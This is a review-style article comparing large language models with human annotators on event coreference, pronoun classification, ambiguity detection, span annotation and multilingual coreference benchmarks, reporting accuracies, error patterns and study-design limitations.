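Zhao, Xue and Min (2023) made the first direct comparison on cross-document event coreference, in *Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution*. They chose 100 news articles on ten topics from the time of the coronavirus pandemic. One program marked the event mentions, and another rewrote each sentence to make sense on its own, for instance by replacing "she" with "Dr. Calderwood". CDLM, an earlier language model trained on groups of related documents, then scored the pairs of mentions, and the researchers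 kept the 200 highest-scoring pairs for each topic, or 2,000 in all.

Annotators chose one of nine answers for each pair. "Identity", the only answer that is coreference in the strict sense, means that both mentions refer to the same event. "Not-Related" means that they have none of the listed relations, and "Cannot-Decide" means that the sentences don't give enough information. The other six answers cover three looser relations, each in both directions. In the first, one mention refers to a set of events and the other to a member of that set, such as all the announcements at a convention and one of those announcements. In the second, one refers to a whole event and the other to a part of it, such as the convention and its opening ceremony. In the third, one refers to a general concept and the other to a concrete instance of it.

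The trained annotators were four graduate students in computational linguistics who had worked with events before. They had an hour of instruction, a practice batch and a meeting to settle disagreements. Three of them labelled each pair. The crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk. Of the 56 who tried a screening task, Zhao and colleagues kept the six who reached at least 80% accuracy on "Not-Related" pairs. They prompted GPT-4 once per pair, with no worked examples, and required an explanation with each answer.

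The trained annotators matched the reference labels on 69.85% of the pairs, GPT-4 on 64.00% and the crowdworkers on 42.65%. Answering "Not-Related" every time would have scored 35.85%. The trained annotators did not outscore GPT-4 on every topic.

| Topic | Trained annotators | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protests at BlizzCon, a gaming convention | 53.0% | 45.5% | 38.5% |
| The dos Santos family in Angola | 60.5% | 64.5% | 42.5% |
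| Officials in Ho Chi Minh City | 61.0% | 62.0% | 33.5% |
| A cyclone | 65.0% | 55.5% | 36.5% |
| A wildfire | 71.5% | 69.5% | 34.5% |
| Protests against a telescope in Hawaii | 72.0% | 53.0% | 43.5% |
| A cruise ship investigation | 75.5% | 72.0% | 44.5% |
| Face masks sold by the brand Skims | 77.0% | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| The resignation of Scotland's chief medical officer | 81.0% | 75.5% | 49.5% |
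| A tiger with COVID at the Bronx Zoo | 82.0% | 74.5% | 53.5% |

BlizzCon was the hardest topic for both trained annotators and GPT-4, for the same reason that the Doctor Who reports are difficult. The articles used "revoke", "take", "cancel" and "retract" for a single event, when the company Blizzard withdrew a player's prize money. They also used "protest" for several different events, including street protests in Hong Kong, the player's own protest during a livestream, and the demonstrations at the convention. In the tiger articles, by contrast, "test" nearly always meant the same test.

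The results by answer show where GPT-4 lost ground. The table gives F1 scores.

| Reference label | Share of pairs | Trained annotators | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 34.0% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Not-Related | 35.9% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Set-Member | 6.9% | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Member-Set | 7.0% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Concept-Instance | 3.8% | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
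| Instance-Concept | 2.8% | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Whole-Subevent | 3.5% | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Subevent-Whole | 1.9% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Cannot-Decide | 4.4% | 0.29 | never chosen | 0.04 |

GPT-4 overused "Identity". Its recall was 0.91 but its precision was only 0.69, which implies about 890 "Identity" answers, compared with 680 in the reference. About 275 of those answers were false links, compared with 85 for the trained annotators. GPT-4 got 68 more pairs right than the annotators on the two most common labels combined, but 166 fewer on the four labels for sets and members and for concepts and instances.

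A researcher who only wants to know whether two mentions corefer can count all the looser relations as "no". Accuracy is then about 90% for the trained annotators, 83% for GPT-4 and 78% for the crowdworkers. Always answering "no" would give 66%. GPT-4 added 275 false links and missed 63 true ones, while the trained annotators added 85 and missed 116.

### The restocked masks and the second home

One of GPT-4's false links concerns face masks sold by Skims, Kim Kardashian's clothing brand. In the first sentence, she has "continued to restock" the masks, which have sold out "yet again". In the second, she promises to donate money as soon as the brand "restocked". The answer "Identity" requires knowing that both verbs refer to the same restocking. The first sentence implies several restockings, while the second concerns a single one that was still to come when she made the promise. Neither sentence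 has a date, so the reference label is "Cannot-Decide".

GPT-4 answered "Identity" and explained that both sentences refer to the same event of restocking face masks, which repeats the answer without supporting it. Even an annotator who assumed that the promised restocking belonged to the series would have had to choose "Set-Member", so "Identity" is wrong with or without that assumption.

The other pair concerns Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer, who resigned after breaking her own lockdown advice. The first sentence describes her "visiting" her second home "this weekend and last", which makes two visits. The second mentions photographs, taken on a Saturday, of her and her family "visiting" Earlsferry, which is one visit. The correct answer is therefore "Set-Member". GPT-4 again chose "Identity", noting that the person and the action were the same, but it overlooked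 the number of visits, even though this time the sentences contained the information needed.

Both mistakes merge events that should stay separate. An event count based on GPT-4's links would probably be too low, because false links outnumbered missed ones by more than four to one.

GPT-4 also correctly labelled a pair that confused the trained annotators. One sentence mentions the "controversy" over the masks, and the other says this was not the first time the brand had caused racial "controversy". GPT-4 identified the first controversy as an instance of the second, more general one. But its explanation got the details of the first controversy wrong, so a correct label did not guarantee sound reasoning.

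### Errors by the trained annotators

The trained annotators often made mistakes when they didn't know the subject. None of them were familiar with the dos Santos family or the officials in Ho Chi Minh City, the only two topics on which GPT-4 scored higher. Zhao and colleagues attribute this result to missing background knowledge. But the differences are only eight pairs and two pairs out of 200, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 was better on these topics.

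Background knowledge also affected how annotators labeled individual pairs. One sentence said that Blizzard punished the player Blitzchung for a protest, and another described him joining a protest in a video game called "Free Hong Kong". Annotators who had followed the affair knew that the first protest took place during a livestream of a different game, and could answer "Not-Related" at once. Those who hadn't might choose "Cannot-Decide", or infer from the words "esport player" and "video game" that the two protests were the same.

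People also often choose an answer when the reference label is "Cannot-Decide". Of the 88 pairs with that label, the trained annotators identified 20 and the crowdworkers 4. The trained annotators gave that answer 49 times, so more than half of their abstentions were wrong. GPT-4 never abstained and so identified none of the 88, but that is only 20 fewer than these students. Never abstaining also has little effect on the overall score, lowering it by at most 4.4 percentage points on this collection.

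### How far the design supports the ranking

The reference labels favour the trained annotators because the labels came from meetings where these same annotators and the paper's first author discussed the annotators' disagreements. The score of 69.85% therefore measures how well their first answers match their own later consensus.

However, GPT-4 was probably compared with a vote of three people rather than a typical individual. The paper describes the trained annotators' precision and recall as averages, but each of their topic scores corresponds to a whole number of correct pairs out of 200. One combined answer per pair would produce whole numbers, while an average over three people would usually produce fractions. Voting tends to remove careless mistakes, so a single trained annotator may have scored lower, perhaps no higher than GPT-4.

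If the scores do come from votes, they also show how much the discussions changed. The combined answer was wrong on 603 pairs. On 380 pairs, all three annotators had given different answers and the researchers picked one at random. Even if all those picks were wrong, that leaves 223 pairs on which the meeting overruled an answer shared by at least two annotators. Fleiss' kappa among the trained annotators was only 0.49. A majority vote among trained people, which many projects use as their reference, would have been a poor substitute for discussion here.

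GPT-4 also received less guidance than people did. Their guidelines included definitions and examples, whereas the sample prompt in the paper lists the nine answers by name only. This could explain some of GPT-4's trouble with "Concept-Instance" and "Set-Member", whose meanings are not obvious, but it is a less convincing explanation for "Cannot-Decide", which needs no definition.

The 
way the pairs were selected limits how far these percentages apply to other data. CDLM kept only promising pairs, so 34% were coreferent, compared with about 5% in the ECB+ test set. GPT-4 wrongly linked 21% of the pairs that were not "Identity", and the trained annotators wrongly linked 6%. If their error rates stayed the same where only 5% of pairs corefer, about 19% of GPT-4's links and 40% of the annotators' links would be correct. Those estimates are too low, since most pairs in an unfiltered collection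 are easier to reject than the pairs CDLM kept, but precision would very likely fall for both. The recall figures leave out coreferent pairs that CDLM scored too low, because no annotator saw them. The answers were also not combined into clusters, where a few false links can join large groups of mentions.

The rewriting also introduced errors. An article about a British rail project, High Speed 2, reported that up to 80% of the saplings planted on two farmers' land had died, and the rewriting program added "in the Battle of High Speed Rail 2". An annotator who knew the project would recognise the mistake, but others might take the battle to be real. The program that marked events also made mistakes sometimes. For example, it tagged "accused" in a phrase about three accused people, and some annotators then linked the word to other accusations. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often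 either kind of error occurred or whether it harmed people's annotations more than GPT-4's.

They conclude that using untrained crowdworkers for this kind of task no longer makes sense. The evidence comes from six people who passed a test on one of the nine labels. The crowdworkers reached 80% on "Not-Related" in the screening but recognised only 49% of such pairs in the main task, so the screening evidently didn't work. Stricter checks throughout the work, like the hidden test documents that Aralikatte and Søgaard used, might have given a different result. The only model tested was the 2023 version of GPT-4, so the 64% can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

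### One person, several people or anyone

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) compares much newer models on a narrower task, classifying uses of "they". English speakers use the pronoun in at least three ways. Plural "they" refers to a group. Generic "they" refers to any member of a class, such as any expert. Specific singular "they" refers to one particular person whose gender is unknown or non-binary, such as a lawyer the speaker has mentioned. An annotator must work out whom the pronoun refers to before choosing among these uses, so the task depends on coreference even though the output is a single label.

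The 174 test items were real Reddit comments, balanced across the three uses. Hartmann supplied the reference labels, and a colleague trained in linguistics agreed with them at a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. The 73 human participants were all women aged 20 to 27, because earlier research suggests that young women use singular "they" most readily. Seven were local students who had done well in linguistics classes. The rest were crowdworkers, 41 of whom had registered skills in "English language". Each person read a 250-word explanation, worked through ten examples and then labelled 48 comments, which is much less preparation than Zhao's annotators received. Models were given the same explanation without the ten examples and labelled all 174 items. The study tested more than 40 combinations of model and prompt.

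| Annotator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best individual person, on her own 48 items | 95.7% |
| Kimi K3 with web search | 94.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview with access to context | 93.6% |
| GPT-5, told to request context if needed | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 with web search | 91.7% |
| Majority vote of the students and "English language" crowdworkers | 86.2% |
| Local students, average | 80.8% |
| 20 people selected for good performance, average | 78.5% |
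| Crowdworkers without registered language skills, average | 69.0% |
| Crowdworkers with registered language skills, average | 68.5% |

The best person still scored higher than every model when Hartmann rescored the models on only the items she had annotated. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest with 89.9%, about three comments behind. Because the lead was so small and she was the best of 73 people, some luck was probably involved. The gap between the leading models and the average person is far too large for luck to explain.

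Of the 41 crowdworkers who had registered language skills, 23 did too badly to be kept in the selected group, and registering the skill made no difference to accuracy. The seven local students are closer to the research assistants a linguist would hire, but there were too few of them to show a statistically significant advantage over the crowdworkers. The results are good evidence that current models beat lightly instructed people on this task, but they don't show how a model would compare with someone who had practised and received feedback.

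Kimi K3 made no errors on plural "they" and did worst on specific singular uses, though even there it was not significantly worse than the selected people. People had the most trouble with generic "they". Since plural uses are by far the most common in ordinary text, Hartmann estimates that accuracy on an unbalanced sample would be 98.6% for the best model and 92.3% for the selected people. The first figure is less useful to a linguist studying the spread of specific singular "they", because the model's errors fall mainly on those uses.

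Some of the human errors came from the codebook. It told annotators to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but elsewhere it described statements that apply to all members of a class as generic, and "everyone" takes a singular verb. Many people therefore chose "generic" and explained why in their comments. Models tended to follow the rule as written, so their high scores did not reveal the problem. Hartmann revised the categories for future work. Such problems are a good reason to have people annotate at least the first sample, but this one explains few of their errors. Accepting "generic" on the three affected items raises the selected group's average only from 78.5% to 79.7%.

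Some Reddit comments make sense only within their discussion thread. In one, the writer complains that "them" (an artist, according to an earlier comment) is posting on social media but not answering an email. On items that Hartmann had marked as depending on the thread, GPT-5 did worse in both versions that could open the thread than in the one that could not. With a prompt that encouraged restraint, it opened the thread for only 14 of 34 such items. Without that prompt, it opened the thread for 28 of the 34, but also opened 78 threads that Hartmann considered unnecessary, and its accuracy was 84% on items where it opened the thread and 94% on the others.

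The last comparison can't establish that reading the thread caused the errors, because the items the model looked up may have been harder. The comparison between versions is better evidence, but it covers only one model. The way a model gets context seems to matter as much as whether it gets any. In the overall ranking, GPT-5 scored 90.7% without context, 89.7% with a link to the thread and 93.1% when told to ask for context if it needed it. The top-ranked model, Kimi K3, had web search.

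GPT-5 was still right 80% of the time when it didn't open a thread that Hartmann thought necessary. The comments may have contained more clues than he had noticed, or the model may have guessed well. Accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. Hartmann had also removed the comments in which "they" was truly ambiguous, and none of the three labels allowed the models to abstain. The study therefore doesn't test whether the high-scoring models would abstain when the reference was unclear.

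### Resolving a pronoun and recognising ambiguity

*CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) uses AmbiCoref, a collection of 1,930 short sentences generated from templates, each with two people and a pronoun. The pronoun is clear in 962 sentences and ambiguous in 968. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", a clear case, the verb makes Matthew the likely referent. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", an ambiguous one, either woman could be moving.

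Shore and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with several prompts. The basic prompt contained only the sentence and a question, such as who is moving. The others mentioned in different ways that the answer might be "ambiguous". A good annotator should name the right person in the clear sentences and answer "ambiguous" in the rest.

| Prompt | GPT-4o: clear sentences right | GPT-4o: ambiguity detected | Llama 3.1: clear sentences right | Llama 3.1: ambiguity detected |
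|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87.7% | 22.9% | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Answer "ambiguous" if the question is ambiguous | 41.9% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 5.5% |
| Stop and consider whether there is enough context | 37.3% | 89.7% | 61.5% | 44.4% |
| Wait, can the context resolve the ambiguity? | 5.2% | 99.6% | 63.8% | 24.9% |
| Is there any doubt about the answer? | 35.5% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 3.5% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 17.1% | 93.3% | 42.9% | 75.2% |

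With the basic prompt, both models resolved the clear pronouns well, but Llama 3.1 also named someone in nearly all the ambiguous sentences, and GPT-4o did so in more than three quarters of them. Prompts that made GPT-4o better at detecting ambiguity also made it report ambiguity where there was little. With the "wait" prompt, it detected almost every ambiguous sentence but resolved only one in twenty clear sentences correctly. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, had the same problem. In one result, it resolved 41.6% of the clear sentences correctly and detected 73.2% of the ambiguous ones. In the other, it resolved 36.0% correctly and detected 84.5%.

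Any annotator that is unsure faces some trade-off, so a useful test is whether a model can distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones better than chance. A model that answered "ambiguous" at random on 83% of all sentences could get at most 17% of the clear ones right. GPT-4o got 42% right at that detection rate, so it distinguished them to some extent. Llama 3.1 with the "wait" prompt did not, since it got 64% of the clear sentences right, while random abstention at the same rate would leave up to 75% of them answered.

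People did much better in the published figures, getting 76.8% of the clear sentences right and detecting 78.5% of the ambiguous ones, but they were scored more generously. They had five options, from "definitely" one person through "mostly ambiguous" to "definitely" the other. An answer such as "probably Matthew" counted as correct for a clear sentence and as detecting the ambiguity for an ambiguous one. The models, with the prompts in the table, had to choose between a name and "ambiguous". If only "definitely" answers count as correct, human accuracy on the clear sentences drops to 50.9%, which is still better than GPT-4o's most balanced results, but not by much. The fair comparison probably lies between the two ways of scoring people.

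Shore and colleagues also gave the models the same five options and instructions that people had received. GPT-4o picked the intended person, definitely or probably, in 79.5% of the clear sentences, slightly more often than people did. But its answers changed much less than people's when the sentences became ambiguous. The models' accuracy also differed more by gender. Counting only "definitely" answers, GPT-4o was right on 52.3% of the clear sentences about men and 34.9% of those about women, compared with 47.9% and 29.3% for Llama 3.1 and 52.9% and 49.1% for people. For a researcher comparing how newspapers write about men and women, this gender gap would matter more than overall accuracy.

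A prompt that works on one task may fail on another. With the same "answer 'ambiguous'" instruction, GPT-4o detected 83% of the ambiguities in pronouns but none in 62 ambiguous items from a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The AmbiCoref sentences are also short and artificial. News articles contain more clues to a pronoun's referent, but also more candidates.

Shore and colleagues suspect that training causes the problem, because the usual tests give a model credit for a confident guess but none for answering "I don't know". If so, the problem could shrink quickly once the scoring changes. Their experiments don't test this explanation.

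In *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025) tested three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on sentences like "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", where "it" could refer to the engine, the boxcar or the train they now form. When the researchers replaced "it" with "the" and let the models continue, all three gave the word for the combined object a higher probability after "attached" than after "detached". Yet the models had difficulty identifying the pronoun as ambiguous unless the prompt raised the possibility, so a model can apparently represent more than one reading but give only one in its answer.

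### Abstention in newer models

Tests from 2026 suggest that models still fail to abstain, even though Hartmann's results show that newer models are much better at resolving references. None of the 2026 tests repeats the experiments with event pairs or AmbiCoref sentences.

The most recent is *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Phi-4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The models had up to ten turns to deal with ambiguous requests from a simulated user, and the prompt didn't mention ambiguity. They tended to answer in the first turn without asking what the user meant, and often made false assumptions. On one test set, most conversations contained at least one. The two commercial models did better than the open ones, partly because they correctly guessed the intended meaning more often, which raises accuracy but doesn't make a model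 more likely to abstain.

The experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) is closer to coreference, because the models have to work out which object a phrase refers to. They were always told to place "the spiral piece", and could pick a piece or take no action. One board had only one piece that fitted the description, and another also had five lookalikes. As the number of lookalikes rose, accuracy fell sharply, but the models took no action hardly more often. A measure of how widely they spread probability across the possible pieces also barely changed, so a researcher could not have used it to find the doubtful cases.

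*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that leading models answered solvable questions well but were poor at abstaining when a question lacked essential information. Some recognised during their reasoning that something was missing, then gave a definite answer anyway. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, improved both detection and abstention but left a gap between them. For annotation, this means that a model may mention a doubt in its explanation and still give a definite label.

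These tasks differ from annotation because a chatbot user usually wants an answer, so a reasonable guess can be the helpful response. An annotation codebook can instead define "Cannot-Decide" as the correct label and give examples of it. Current models follow written rules well, as the "everyone" items showed, so they may abstain more often with such a codebook than these tests suggest. A researcher can easily check this by including known undecidable pairs in the test sample and scoring them separately. Hartmann recommends asking whether an item is ambiguous before asking for its label, which is plausible, but his experiment did not try it. In event annotation, the same check should cover missing details, since a model that avoids abstaining may also fill in a place or a death toll that the report never gives.

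Forced answers are more harmful when later research uses them as reference labels. *From Single- to Cross-Document* (2026), a collection for testing how well models analyse events, takes its coreference labels from a majority vote among GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. For each pair of events, the models choose the relation with the highest confidence and check it against logical rules. When two events are labelled coreferent, the procedure passes the relations of one on to the other. This avoids comparing every pair, but one false "same event" label can introduce errors into other relations. If the three models share a tendency to link events on weak evidence, a new model with the same tendency will score well against their labels, while a more cautious one will lose marks for abstaining.

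## Benchmark tests on spans and linked structures

In most projects, unlike in the coreference comparisons, annotators have to find the units themselves, such as event mentions or passages that contain an error, and mistakes at this step carry over to the next. If a model finds 80% of the mentions and its misses fall at random, it can recover only about 64% of the links, because it has to find both mentions to link them.

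Researchers test this fuller task with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts with reference labels. These let them score many systems in the same way, but few include results from people who did the task under the same conditions as the models.

### Marking problems in a text

Kasner and colleagues gave their six models three span tasks. The first was to mark six kinds of problem in short computer-written texts that summarise data, such as weather forecasts. These included statements that contradicted the data, could not be checked against it or were misleading. The second task was to mark major and minor errors in translations from English into nine languages, and the third was to mark 18 propaganda techniques in news articles of about 900 words. The human labels came from crowdworkers for the computer-written texts, professional translators for the translations and experts for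 the propaganda.

The models returned their annotations as a structured list. Each entry contained a reason, the exact words of the span and its category number. The reason came first so that the model would explain a problem before labelling it.

On a development set of 84 computer-written texts, removing the detailed guidelines from the prompt cut Llama 3.3's F1 from 0.20 to 0.11 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.25 to 0.20. Adding five worked examples helped Llama 3.3 but hurt DeepSeek-R1. When Llama 3.3 had to reason step by step, it generated arguments against marking many real errors. It then marked 0.8 spans per text instead of 2.4, and its F1 fell to 0.09.

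On the computer-written texts, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 mostly agreed with crowdworkers at least as well as crowdworkers agreed with each other. On propaganda, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.16 against the experts' labels on gamma, which measures agreement on the position and category of spans. The experts scored 0.31 with each other before settling their disagreements.

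Agreement was low even on the computer-written texts. When the researchers annotated twelve of these texts themselves, their average F1 with each other was 0.44. F1 can also fall when one annotator finds a real problem that the other missed, so Kasner and colleagues checked a sample by hand.

They judged 216 model annotations from the computer-written texts and the propaganda articles, without knowing which model had made each one. They found 49.5% fully correct. For the three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking), the figure was 56.4%. They then judged 108 crowdworker annotations of the computer-written texts:

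| Judgment of the crowdworkers' annotations | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49 | 45% |
| Partly correct | 4 | 4% |
| Real problem, wrong category | 17 | 16% |
| Incorrect | 31 | 29% |
| Undecidable | 7 | 6% |

The 56% to 45% comparison probably understates how well the reasoning models did against the crowdworkers, because the models' sample included propaganda, which was difficult for every model. But the sample had equal numbers from each category, so rare categories counted as much as common ones, and only one researcher judged each annotation. The check also covers only what annotators marked, so a model that marked three obvious errors and missed ten others would have a perfect score.

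The correct model annotations had only 24% overlap with human annotations of the same category, and 51% when category was ignored, so many of them received little or no credit in the automatic scores.

Models often found a real problem but chose the wrong category, for example labelling a contradiction as incoherence. They also marked too much, treating stray formatting code in the propaganda articles as a problem and rounded numbers as misleading. Kasner and colleagues think that more detailed guidelines or more examples could fix these mistakes. Other mistakes came from misreading the data, as when a model reported that wind speed measurements were missing although the data included them. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error while explaining that the passage agreed with the data.

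### Translation errors and misplaced positions

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) tested four newer models on translation errors: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. It used two codebooks, a detailed one that asks for each error's category (such as mistranslation or punctuation) and severity, and a simple one that asks only for severity. The models received adapted versions of the guidelines written for people.

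Each model had to quote the span and give its start and end character positions. For every model, at least 80% of the positions did not match the quoted words. Models process text in chunks that are often several characters long, which probably makes it hard for them to count characters. Almaghout and colleagues repaired the positions by searching the text for the quoted words and taking the first match. This can select the wrong place if a phrase occurs more than once, but using the models' own positions would have misplaced most of the annotations.

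The table gives F1 scores after the repair. The detailed codebook covers two language pairs from 2023, and the simple one covers 14 from 2025. The ranges run from the lowest to the highest score among the four models.

| | Detailed: two people | Detailed: model and person | Simple: two people | Simple: model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spans that overlap at all | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
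| Overlapping characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.43 | 0.16–0.18 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.32 | 0.21–0.22 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Texts without errors | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 | 0.47 | 0.05–0.37 |

With the simple codebook, people scored nearly as high on characters as on overlap, while the models' scores fell by almost half. The models therefore often marked the right area but not the same characters within it, although the repair could explain some of the gap.

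The models' agreement with people varied a lot by type of error. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on mistranslations as well as people agreed with each other (0.37). On punctuation, two people agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.28, but no model exceeded 0.06. All four models scored zero on several rare categories, including untranslated text.

The human labels were not reliable either. In a private collection covering 70 language pairs, agreement between the two rounds of human annotation was negative or close to zero for translations from English into Hindi and Thai. In both languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests something had gone wrong in the other round. A model can thus help find bad human labels even when its own labels aren't good enough to replace them.

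Almaghout and colleagues turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for GPT-OSS. Reasoning models generally did better in the earlier span study, so these models might have scored higher with more reasoning.

### Whole-document coreference

The CRAC shared task is a yearly competition in coreference resolution. Teams train or prompt their systems on public data, then run them on test texts whose reference labels are hidden. The systems must find the mentions and group them into clusters. The organisers rank the systems by the CoNLL score, the average of three measures of agreement on clusters, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Mentions that corefer with no other mention don't count towards the ranking.

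*Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition added a separate track for large language models. The competition covered 22 datasets in 17 languages and had nine systems, four of which used large language models. A conventional system, CorPipe, won with 75.8, and the best large language model scored 63.0. In 2026, with 27 datasets in 19 languages and ten systems, CorPipe won again with 77.1, but the best large language model reached 74.3.

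The data changed between the two years, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the organisers retrained the same simple baseline system each time. The best large language model beat the baseline by 12% in 2025 and by 36% in 2026.

CorPipe also uses a pretrained language model, umT5-xxl, and the winning version averages the predictions of seven trained copies. Only the way it produces its answer is conventional. It tags words to show where mentions are, then calculates how likely each mention is to refer back to each earlier one. The large language models instead write the text out again with annotations. For "Maria called her brother", the output might be "Maria/1 called her/1 brother/2", where the same number means the same person.

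This table from the 2026 results includes recall and precision on mentions, averaged over the datasets.

| System | Underlying model | CoNLL score | Mention recall | Mention precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorPipe, seven copies | umT5-xxl, trained on the task | 77.1 | 87% | 88% |
| LatticeNLP | Gemma 3 27B, trained on the task | 74.3 | 81% | 86% |
| UWB | Mainly Gemma 3 27B, trained on the task | 73.8 | 81% | 83% |
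| PortNLP | Qwen3 14B, trained on the task | 68.7 | 74% | 83% |
| Baseline | mBERT, trained on the task | 54.5 | 68% | 85% |
| Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted only | 46.2 | 54% | 74% |

Landcore is closest to how most annotation projects use a model. Its prompt described each dataset's annotation rules and usually included three annotated passages of up to 500 words. Landcore missed almost half the mentions and scored lower than the baseline, whose underlying model dates from 2018. This result comes from one team's prompt and one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a larger model might do considerably better. But training on the task clearly made a big difference for the other language models.

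Some of the missing mentions are pronouns that speakers of many languages can leave out because the verb makes the subject clear. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* gives a Spanish sentence about a train driver who saw a car on the track and "intentó frenar" (tried to brake). "Intentó" has no written subject, so the annotator must insert an empty mention and link it to the driver. On the eleven datasets with such mentions, Landcore's F1 on them ranged from 0 to 47, while LatticeNLP's ranged from 70 to 90.

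The main score also doesn't depend on where mentions begin and end. A system gets credit for "the driver of the train" if it identifies the head word, "driver". LatticeNLP and UWB took advantage of this by marking only head words, which made the task easier to learn. When the organisers required exact spans, LatticeNLP's score fell from 74.3 to 41.8, while that of PortNLP, which marks whole spans, fell only from 68.7 to 65.3. For a project that needs complete spans, PortNLP's output may be more useful despite its lower rank.

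Events were much harder than people and things. The organisers treat clusters that include a verb as a rough stand-in for events. On these, CorPipe scored 38, LatticeNLP 32 and Landcore 6, compared with 74, 71 and 42 on clusters that include a noun. Clusters with a verb are rare in the data, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a good overall score is evidently a poor guide to performance on event coreference.

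Distance between mentions was less of a problem than one might expect. LatticeNLP annotates six sentences at a time and can look back over about 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of already annotated text, which includes the most recent mention of the same person or thing in 99.8% of cases. It had the best score on the documents with the longest clusters, mostly novels. UWB's score dropped by about 15 points on these documents, although it uses a similar model and had nearly the same overall score as LatticeNLP.

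The competition does not score human annotators, so it can't show whether a CoNLL score of 74 is better or worse than a trained person's.

### Missed mentions by language

*Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, by LatticeNLP developers Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026), compares how densely people and a model mark mentions in each dataset. The model was a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, trained once on all 27 datasets together, while the system they entered in the competition had 27 billion parameters. The table shows twelve of the datasets.

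| Dataset | Reference mentions per 100 tokens | Model's mentions per 100 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 7.7 | 0.2 | −98% |
| Ancient Hebrew | 27.0 | 8.5 | −69% |
| Hungarian (SzegedKoref) | 12.5 | 7.1 | −43% |
| Lithuanian | 12.4 | 7.6 | −39% |
| Old Church Slavonic | 35.8 | 22.6 | −37% |
| French (Democrat) | 27.9 | 19.9 | −29% |
| Czech (PDT) | 22.2 | 15.9 | −28% |
| Spanish | 15.6 | 13.0 | −16% |
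| Turkish | 38.4 | 35.8 | −7% |
| English (GUM) | 28.1 | 27.4 | −3% |
| Polish | 34.9 | 36.2 | +4% |
| French (LitBank) | 13.6 | 22.3 | +64% |

Across all 27 datasets, the model marked about 16% fewer mentions than people did. The largest shortfalls were in ancient languages with little training data. The human counts come from the training texts and the model's from a separate set, so small differences mean little. The model can also mark the right number of mentions and still make many errors. In Turkish, it marked only 7% fewer mentions than people did, but its CoNLL score was 46.

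The two French datasets contain similar literary texts, but the density of mentions in their reference annotations differs by a factor of two. Democrat's annotators marked every referring expression, while LitBank's marked only certain types, such as people, places and vehicles. The model learned something like an average of the two codebooks and marked about 20 to 22 mentions per 100 tokens in both datasets, which was too few for Democrat and too many for LitBank.

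In the competition itself, the larger system, LatticeNLP, marked about 5% fewer coreferring mentions than the human reference across all the test sets combined, while Landcore marked 27% fewer.

### Event links in long contracts

In *LegalCore*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested event coreference in 100 legal contracts of about 2,500 tokens each. The contracts average 232 event mentions each, compared with 15 per document in ECB+. Two trained annotators marked the mentions, then linked those within the same numbered section, then those in different sections. On five contracts that both annotated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80 for mentions, 0.70 for links within sections and 0.75 for links across sections.

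Contracts repeat their wording for precision, so most links between a mention and the nearest earlier one in its cluster are short. Of all links, 56% are under 50 tokens long, but 19% span more than 200 tokens and dozens span more than 1,000.

The models were GPT-4, Llama-3.1, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen-2.5, all now old. They marked event mentions one sentence at a time. For coreference, they received the whole contract with the correct mentions already marked and had to find all the clusters at once. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. For coreference links, it uses the MUC measure, which ignores mentions that do not corefer with any other mention.

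| Model | Finding mentions, no examples | Finding mentions, two examples | Linking mentions, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.7 | 77.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 61.5 | 60.5 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 49.9 | 58.9 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 47.9 | 54.3 | 2.2 |

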